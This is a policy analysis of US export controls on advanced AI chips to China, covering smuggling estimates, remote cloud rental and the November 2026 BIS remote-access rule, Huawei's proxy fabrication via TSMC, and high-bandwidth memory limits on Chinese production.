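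CNAS collected one kind of evidence itself, by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same stock. But the listings show that dealers felt able to offer controlled chips openly, and Epoch notes that selling them is not illegal within China.

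Smuggled chips may be less useful because they are harder to maintain. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can fix faults. The lack of reliable maintenance is a bigger handicap for training than for inference on a few servers.

### What trade figures could add

Trade statistics could provide a different check that needs neither indictments nor a guess at the detection rate. Every shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. In an invented example, if China recorded $4 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $1 billion of server exports to China, $3 billion of servers would be missing from Malaysia's export records.

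Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a Chinese importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, but a Malaysian exporter who has promised a supplier that they will stay in Malaysia has a strong reason to misdescribe them or declare another destination. If the missing $3 billion in the example were all machines like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 170,000 H100e.

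But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going next. If a Malaysian factory builds a server and a dealer in Hong Kong or Singapore then sells it to China, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong or Singapore. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. The two customs services can also classify the same machine differently, as a server in one country and as computer parts in the other. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but that would explain a difference of several per cent, not a fourfold one.

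The "server" category also includes ordinary machines with no accelerator and machines with chips that the rules allowed China to buy. So even if someone had concealed every missing shipment, the gap would be an upper limit on controlled AI hardware along this route. It would leave out anything that smugglers also hid from Chinese customs, and anything that reached China through Thailand, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

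The timing of such a gap can be more informative than its size. Differences in how two countries record trade tend to persist from year to year, whereas smuggling should grow when the United States tightens its controls and shrink when legal chips become easier to buy. If the gap changed when the rules did, and did not appear in the figures for other Malaysian electronics, it would be hard to explain by differences in record-keeping.

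## Renting restricted chips from data centres abroad

In 2025, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting servers that another company had lawfully imported into Malaysia or Japan and using them over the internet from Beijing. This kind of remote access requires no false shipping papers, because the chips stay where the importer said they would. Until November 2026, much of the industry believed it was legal.

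### Why controls on shipping missed it

A customer who rents computing sends a program and data to the provider, which runs the program on its chips and sends back the results, so only data crosses the border. US export rules apply when someone sends goods, software or technical information abroad, or transfers them to someone else there, and an ordinary rental seems to do neither. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

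The October 2023 revision required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text did not expressly cover a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, that bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant. Companies seem to have assumed that such purchases needed no licence, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to receive the chips. It also stated that it did not oblige genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

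BIS's claim that the 2023 wording already covered data centres with a majority Chinese user is "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's urging Congress to pass a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS could correctly reply that the new law would cover much more than rentals of over half a data centre. But a company that read the 2023 text, the earlier advice and the May 2026 guidance together had good reason to think it could rent to Chinese customers.

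### How much Chinese companies rent

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a local cloud company. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports a US government allegation that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. Moonshot reportedly also looked for capacity in Europe.

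Nobody publishes a total for the US compute that China rents through the cloud, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set bounds on it. The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers have reserved leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers the bound to about 9 million.

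Anyone in the world could have rented these 9 million H100e, so the figure is a poor measure of how much Chinese companies did rent. They could have rented all 9 million only if no bank, university or start-up elsewhere had rented any. King's lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate, but then reporters would have to have found nearly every deal. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million.

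Even if only the lower figure is right, renting has given Chinese companies about as much computing as smuggling, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e. King calculates that renting could raise China's computing by over 60%, which implies that the country has at most about 1.1 million H100e of its own. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e, and rentals would then add only a third. Some of the reported capacity may still be under construction, since King counts Malaysian computing that Chinese companies are renting "or will be renting". An estimate of half a million to a million H100e for rented computing seems reasonable, but it is based on press reports and could be much too high or too low.

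### The rule of November 2026, step by step

BIS added section 744.24 to the export regulations on 19 November 2026. The section still applies to exports and transfers of chips, over which BIS has clear authority, but it bases the licence requirement on who will use the chips remotely.

Suppose a server builder wants to sell H100s to a data-centre company in Japan that has some Chinese customers. The builder needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips concerned. The test counts only the computing that goes to these companies, so if the Japanese company owns 50,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to one Chinese customer, the builder can sell it more without a licence under this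 section.

In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so the builder can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the builder to find out how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to show the results. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the builder knows of a prohibited use unless the builder resolves the doubt before going ahead.

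An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own sites, because sites count together if a network connection lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has about 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't make clear whether to count them together.

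The section also covers access through an intermediary. For example, a data centre might rent computing power to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese client, helps train one, or simply provides models to the client. If the data centre knows this, the computing power can count as rented by the Chinese client. A broad reading of "providing" models could cover an ordinary AI company with a single large customer in China, though BIS may not have intended this.

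The obligation continues after delivery. If the Japanese data centre has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but later rents 1,000 H100s to one, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even though the servers haven't moved and even if it bought them second-hand. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier who sells without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

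Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and applying within that time isn't enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the period ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means it could lose its supply of new chips. BIS decides applications case by case.

The exemption for recommender systems lets an online shop or video platform with a Chinese parent keep renting large amounts of computing power for its main business. The software must serve that purpose "exclusively". This restriction matters because the same chips that rank videos can also generate text.

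### What fits under 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a total TPP of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s. The National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer hardware and gives a slightly different figure for the H100.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
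| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Indonesian deal, with 32 racks of the B200 generation, comes to about 83 million TPP, seven times the new limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit is less than half that, which is low enough to cover all the deals that make headlines.

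For inference, though, 750 H100s are a lot. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that on one day in February 2025 it served its main models to the public from an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Those servers produced 168 billion tokens of output that day (a token is a word or part of one). At most 94 H100 servers fit under the threshold, about 41% of DeepSeek's number. At the same efficiency, they would produce about 70 billion tokens a day, enough for some 100 million answers of 500 words each.

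The threshold constrains training much more than running, although the Bureau of Industry and Security states in the preamble that the rule addresses computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That took about two months, and on 752 H100s it would take about five. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore still train a strong model of 2024 without a licence, but the largest training runs of 2026 need far more chips.

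BIS's reading of the 2023 wording narrows the gap somewhat. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental is only 9.5 million TPP, but it is more than half of the data centre's computing power, so BIS would say that the seller of those chips needed a licence. A Chinese company can therefore rent 750 H100s without a licence only in a data centre with at least 1,500. Large cloud providers easily meet that condition, but small operators whose business is built around one Chinese tenant do not. Nvidia has reportedly adopted a similar rule and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies.

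### What a seller or provider can find out

A cloud provider knows the name on the contract, the account that pays and where users log in from. A company register may show the direct shareholders. But the provider may be unable to trace a parent company through several holding companies in countries with closed registers, or discover a private agreement that gives an investor control. BIS demands checks on ownership and control partly because it expects Chinese companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Megaspeed's Chinese origins are an example of how such histories can complicate these checks. The chip seller is further from the customer and mostly sees what the data centre chooses to pass on.

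The presumption of knowledge works well when a data centre's operator refuses to answer, but it does little when the operator lies. In the smuggling cases, buyers gave sellers plenty of information, much of it false. A rental is at least easier to re-examine than a sale, because the customer keeps paying and logging in, and a provider that becomes suspicious can end the customer's access the same day.

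Providers also meter how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and they can measure electricity use and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that providers could use such data to verify some facts about a workload, such as whether it is a large training run, without reading the customer's files. But metering can't identify who benefits. A Singaporean company that trains a model for itself uses the chips in the same way as one that trains it for a client in Shenzhen. Metering is also unlikely to prove that a customer runs only recommender systems, since these can use the same kinds of model as a chatbot. The provider would have to accept the customer's word or inspect its software, which many customers would refuse.

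Splitting capacity among unrelated providers is a harder problem for BIS. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers, it has 7,000 in total, but each provider is under the threshold. None of the providers would know about the others, so none would have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, even if the company balanced its traffic across all ten and a lawyer could argue that this made them "linked".

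Splitting is easier for inference than for large training runs. Each copy of a model runs on one server or a few, and the copies don't need to communicate, so a company can spread inference over many providers with little difficulty beyond the extra contracts. Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, so they are much harder to divide between distant sites. Splitting is also an impractical way to replace the whole rental market, because providers would need nearly 900 separate arrangements to supply King's 670,000 H100e in lots under the threshold. The rule could therefore substantially reduce the total rented and still leave any one company able to run a large service.

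### Objections from industry and host countries

Cloud companies and their lawyers object most to the rule's reach into their customers' business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centre operators to ask who their customers' customers are, so operators may have to renegotiate them. They have until February to do so and obtain a licence, but BIS has not expressly defined the "significant volume" of computing that makes an existing service subject to the deadline. WilmerHale infers that BIS means the 12 million threshold. Even if that is right, an operator whose application is still pending in February would have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its supply of chips.

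WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule, since Congress gave it power only over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS's position is strong when someone ships new chips, because export law has long restricted goods according to their intended use. It is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes, because BIS then has to call the change a "transfer". It looks weakest for services that began before the rule, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence for those services would lift.

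The process behind the rule is also open to criticism. An "interim final" rule takes effect without the usual prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that step, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), makes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes that as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

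On the substance, BIS answers that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese company needs a licence to buy 1,000 H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, so it makes little sense to let the same company rent 1,000 H100s in the building next door. This is partly persuasive, but renting and buying are not equivalent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the opposing case. A government that regulates digital access can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend it at any time, neither of which is possible once the customer owns the chips. On this view, allowing some rentals is better than driving customers to smugglers or Chinese suppliers. However, suspension comes too late once a training run has finished, because the customer can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

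Countries that host data centres also object that Washington now decides which customers a data centre in Johor or Osaka may serve. US partners protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration abandoned it. The new rule sets no country quotas, but BIS will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing of chips. The United States can reply that the hosts want American chips and that it is entitled to attach conditions to them, but this reply would be stronger if the same conditions applied at home. The National Law Review points out that the rule's text covers only data centres abroad, since chips installed in the United States have never been exported. The rule therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka from renting them in Virginia.

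Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures should help to find missing chips, but they will do less to identify tenants, because 95 H100 servers draw only about a megawatt and power use doesn't show who is renting them.

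### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not. Kasanmascheff explains that the act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if the department determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the licence would apply to the access itself, Commerce would no longer have to argue that a server that never moved had been "transferred". It could in principle also regulate rentals inside the United States.

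The act would only give Commerce the power, and the department would still have to write the rules, decide how much computing should trigger them and find out who the customers are. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January. Eastland does not list it among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence act. Part of its purpose may survive in another bill, though. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a revised AI Overwatch Act would bar buyers in China for good from getting the most advanced chips, whether by purchase or by remote access.

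Either approach depends on KYC checks by cloud providers, an idea that Egan and Heim took from the rules requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Their scheme would spare ordinary customers by applying only above a threshold of computing that the government adjusts over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would need enough expertise to act on the reports. In 2024, Heim and colleagues extended the idea, proposing that providers secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers claim and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

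The US government has adopted this in pieces. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. The January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, required Chinese buyers to check their customers. The November rule extends customer checks to data centres around the world, but through their suppliers, and the companies keep most of the records until BIS asks for them.

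Under Egan and Heim's scheme, unlike the November rule, providers would report to a government. An agency that received reports from all ten providers in the earlier example could add up the 7,000 H100s, which no provider could do alone. The reports would have to identify customers consistently, so that ten subsidiaries showed up as one company, and they would have to come from providers in every country with a large rental market. The reporting threshold would also have to be well below 12 million TPP, or a customer who stayed below that level with every provider would never appear in the reports. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary businesses, and their governments might not want the US government to have a list of them.

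## Chips made outside the rules

A Chinese company that can't smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips can buy Huawei's Ascend accelerators instead, and no American supplier can cut it off. But many of the processors in the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 came from Taiwan, and most of the memory came from South Korea, so Huawei's output depended on gaps in the American rules.

### What an AI chip needs

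Engineers design a chip with specialised software, most of it from three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA). A factory prints the design in layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. Each wafer yields dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. A packaging company mounts one or more dies beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips wired together vertically. Developers need software to turn a model into instructions for the chip, and most use Nvidia's CUDA.

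Very few companies can do some of the work of making AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell one to China. TSMC makes most of the world's AI accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A rule that binds these companies can therefore limit supply everywhere, which no rule aimed at thousands of dealers could do.

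Most of these companies are outside the United States, so the US government claims jurisdiction over them through the American technology they use. In December 2024 BIS extended this claim to much of the foreign-made equipment in chip factories. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a single American chip inside such a machine now brings it under the rules, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every machine contains one.

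The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims broad authority over foreign chipmaking tools, but it usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers and relies on their governments to pass matching controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that those governments often follow six months later or not at all, and that Chinese factories use the interval to stockpile. The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, is meant to close this gap. ASML may still sell China an older lithography machine that can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes Ascend processors of that generation for Huawei, though many of its dies are defective.

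### How Huawei obtained dies from TSMC

Since 2020, TSMC has needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei. SMIC was slow to produce Huawei's Ascend dies in volume. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei meanwhile received more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC, in violation of the controls. This is proxy fabrication, in which a front company orders restricted chips from a foreign factory. The factory receives a design and an order from a customer it is allowed to serve.

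The case came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses semiconductors, took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List, and in April Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

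Huawei's 910B chip uses one of these dies and its 910C uses two. If every die had ended up in a working 910C, Huawei would have had about 1.45 million 910Cs, equal to roughly 1.1 million H100e. Some dies will have failed in packaging, but even half that computing power would be close to Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China up to the end of 2025. Huawei may therefore have gained as much computing power from one failure to identify a customer as hundreds of dealers supplied through smuggling.

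The dies were also enough for Huawei's whole output for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those shipments needed about 2.2 million dies at most. SMIC supplied some of those dies, so part of the TSMC stock was left in September 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it then to last up to nine more months.

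### What a chip factory must now presume

Before this case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly gave factories warning signs to look for, such as a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025, BIS explained why these signs had not worked. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still cross the performance threshold. A customer can order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into something more powerful. Contracts may also forbid the factory to examine the design file, which doesn't readily reveal a chip's performance.

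BIS therefore stopped relying on what customers claimed and chose two properties that others could check. The factory always knows which generation of manufacturing process it used, and the factory and the packaging company can work out the number of transistors between them. Since January 2025, both have had to presume that a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores) made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one belongs in the top control tier, 3A090.a. They must also presume that it is for data centres, so they can't fall back on the exemption for consumer chips. The rule gave them three ways to rebut this:

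- An approved or authorised designer certifies the chip's performance.
- The factory packages the chip itself and confirms that its transistor count is below a limit, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company on a BIS list packages the chip and confirms the count.

An approved designer has applied to BIS, passed a review by a government committee and joined a published list. An authorised designer has provisional status. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to supply information that the factory passes on to BIS. Stricter limits on provisional status were due to take effect in April 2026, but a Federal Register notice that month postponed them to 31 December. After that, a designer can remain authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

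The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption but makes it harder to rebut. Factories and packaging companies can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, in another country on three US lists of restricted destinations, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that top-tier chips now need a licence for any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised.

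A company in Singapore might design a television chip with five billion transistors and have TSMC make it on a 12-nanometre process. Until November, the chip could ship freely if an approved packaging company counted its transistors, but the count no longer helps. Singapore is not in either of the allied groups, so the designer can't be authorised and must be approved instead. If the designer isn't approved, TSMC has to treat the chip as an AI accelerator and obtain a licence.

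BIS accepts this drawback because a transistor limit encourages designers to stay just under it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says the rule targets Chinese-owned companies in South-East Asia that divide an AI chip into smaller dies and have Korean or Taiwanese factories make them. It adds that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list are Korean and stand to lose some of that work.

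The effects have already spread beyond AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments, including some for customers outside China, while it checked whether they complied. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware also presents the presumption as new, but only the loss of two ways to rebut it is new. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for advanced-chip designers in Israel, who can't be authorised either.

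The rule would make the Huawei case much harder to repeat in the same form, because a Chinese designer now needs BIS approval before TSMC can treat its chip as harmless. But the rule depends on knowing who owns the designer. A front company in Japan with a hidden Chinese owner could still claim authorised status, at least until BIS reviews its application. In September 2025, eight months after the first version of the presumption, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and server processors, though they offer no documents to support this. If they are right, the chips probably got through because they have few enough transistors to pass the old count.

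### Why memory limits Chinese production

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the weights about 57 times a second and give a single user at most 57 tokens a second. With ordinary memory at 400 gigabytes per second, the limit drops below six. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading of the weights, but it also takes more memory to keep track of their conversations, so a fast processor with slow memory is still idle much of the time.

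China can make the processors. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its output of Ascend chips, so the figures for 2026 are forecasts by outside analysts. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it could use all the leading-edge dies China can produce and had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them.

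Huawei can't get nearly that much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei and its suppliers had built up a stock of about 13 million HBM stacks, of which Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of those arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced HBM controls, and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks per chip, the stock is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues expected it to run out around the end of 2025.

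After that, Huawei depends on CXMT, China's main maker of working memory. CXMT can process roughly 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, and less than half of that capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But HBM needs extra equipment to drill connections through the memory chips and stack them, and CXMT did not have enough. Patel and colleagues expected it to make only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. On that forecast, Huawei's output would fall by well over half that year, even though its supply of processors was growing.

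These figures are uncertain, especially those for next year. A widely reported number for Huawei's 2025 output was 200,000 chips, a quarter of what Patel and colleagues estimate. Their forecast also assumes no smuggled HBM, although they had themselves exposed one scheme that brought it into China. Days after they published, Huawei announced that its 2026 accelerators would use HBM of its own design. Someone would still have to manufacture it, but the announcement suggests that Huawei did not intend simply to wait for CXMT.

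### The forecast for 2026 and Nvidia's halt

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented chips because the Chinese users don't own them. A B300 can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so his central figure is around 800,000 H100-equivalents.

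| Source of chips in Grunewald's forecast | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e, at 2.5 per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | About 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Ascend chips made in China | About 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends from proxy fabrication | The remaining 15% | 48,000 | 120,000 |

The Ascend figure comes to about 270,000 910Cs, within the range that Patel and colleagues gave. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both forecasts are based on the same shortage of HBM.

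The H200 figure now looks too high, though it seemed reasonable after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for licensed sales in January. Nvidia has reported only one quarter of substantial sales, worth $2.4 billion, and says it has stopped shipping. The Earthmade purchase order priced each chip at about $35,000, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 H200s. If those were nearly all that reached Chinese users, and the rest of the forecast held, China's total for 2026 would be about 155,000 B300-equivalents, at the bottom of Grunewald's interval.

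The Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggests a higher total. If Beijing lets them all into the mainland, they alone would provide 240,000 B300-equivalents, and the total would exceed the central forecast. But the report is hard to reconcile with the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter, because 600,000 H200s at that price would cost about $21 billion, nearly nine times as much. The Hong Kong figure may be too high, or may include chips that Nvidia sold in other quarters or to buyers elsewhere. For now, the 2026 total could be anywhere from half of Grunewald's central figure to somewhat above it, and much of the difference depends on whether Beijing lets the chips in.

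The rest of the forecast might not hold either. Grunewald allowed for far less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates for 2025 (the equivalent of 480,000 H100s), which makes sense if companies can buy H200s legally. If they can't, more of them will presumably turn to smugglers or rented servers, so the shortfall in legal imports will be larger than China's actual loss of computing power.

### Chips without American technology

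Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* sets out the legal test of whether a chip is a "direct product" of American technology. If a Chinese company designed a chip with Chinese software and had it made entirely on Chinese equipment, the chip would not meet that test, and BIS would have no authority over the chip itself, wherever it went. The US government could still sanction its buyers.

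A chip made and sold outside US jurisdiction would escape any safety checks required by American law. If Congress required exported accelerators to verify their location, the law would bind only companies that sell chips under US jurisdiction, as would a future rule that made chips refuse to run unapproved models. The Chinese government could require its own checks, but they would serve its purposes, and a buyer in a third country could choose between a chip with American checks, one with Chinese checks and perhaps one with none.

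No accelerator as powerful as the 910C appears to meet this description yet, because SMIC's factories still contain American and other foreign equipment. Huawei is trying to change that through SiCarrier, a toolmaker it set up to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion.

Exports of today's Chinese accelerators seem to be small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to use 3,000 Ascend processors, but her office soon withdrew the statement. American pressure and scarcity both help explain the low exports. Huawei can make only 300,000 chips a year, and Chinese technology firms already smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad to get enough, so it has few to spare. Grunewald expects CXMT to expand its output of HBM, as do Patel and colleagues. Exports large enough to matter become plausible only in 2027 and 2028,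 when Grunewald predicts that Chinese chip production will grow substantially.

### Do controls delay China's industry or speed it up?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. Companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little use for Huawei's, whose software is less mature. The best evidence for this view is Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment, which according to Patel and colleagues rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. Fear of controls had a similar effect on CXMT, which stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, though BIS never did.

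Supporters reply that an industry can spend heavily and still produce little. On the figures above, the shortage of HBM cuts Huawei's potential output in 2026 from over five million chips to about 300,000. The five million figure is an upper limit, since SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' chips, but even a fifth of it would be more than three times 300,000. Patel and colleagues also report that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company tried to train it on Huawei chips, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Their request is good evidence of where the shortage is, because the officials know China's factories and had to choose what to ask for.

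Patel and colleagues campaign for tighter controls, but their data support parts of both arguments. The two sides are often talking about different controls. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China increases demand for Huawei's, whereas a ban on selling HBM and chipmaking tools limits how many Huawei can make. While memory is the bottleneck, extra demand can't produce many more chips in the same year, but it raises prices and attracts investment, which could greatly increase production by the end of the decade.

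It is also unclear how much of that investment American policy caused. China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and it has now held back H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. A government that turns away better foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers would probably have supported Huawei under any American policy. This weakens the case for selling China advanced chips to keep it dependent on them. It doesn't show that controls on memory and tools will hold. One badly timed announcement can undo much of their effect, as the seven million HBM stacks in a single month showed.

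## Running models on small and unregistered hardware

Running one strong model takes about eight accelerators, whereas Huawei needs millions of memory stacks to supply China with accelerators. A weaker model runs on a gaming card. US rules restrict where accelerators may go, but they don't generally require owners to register them or report what they run on them.

### Why inference needs less hardware than training

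Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each token of text, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Inference takes only the first two, but the bigger difference is in the number of tokens. A developer has to put trillions of tokens through the model within a few months, which takes thousands of chips, while a user may want a few thousand tokens in a minute.

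Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 working at 40% of its rated speed would take about 460 years to do that many. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so generating a token takes about 64 billion operations. If computing speed were the only limit, the same H100 could generate about 6,000 tokens a second. But the whole model has to be held in fast memory, and even at half a byte per parameter it would fill the memory of more than six H100s. The minimum hardware needed to run a model therefore usually depends on memory.

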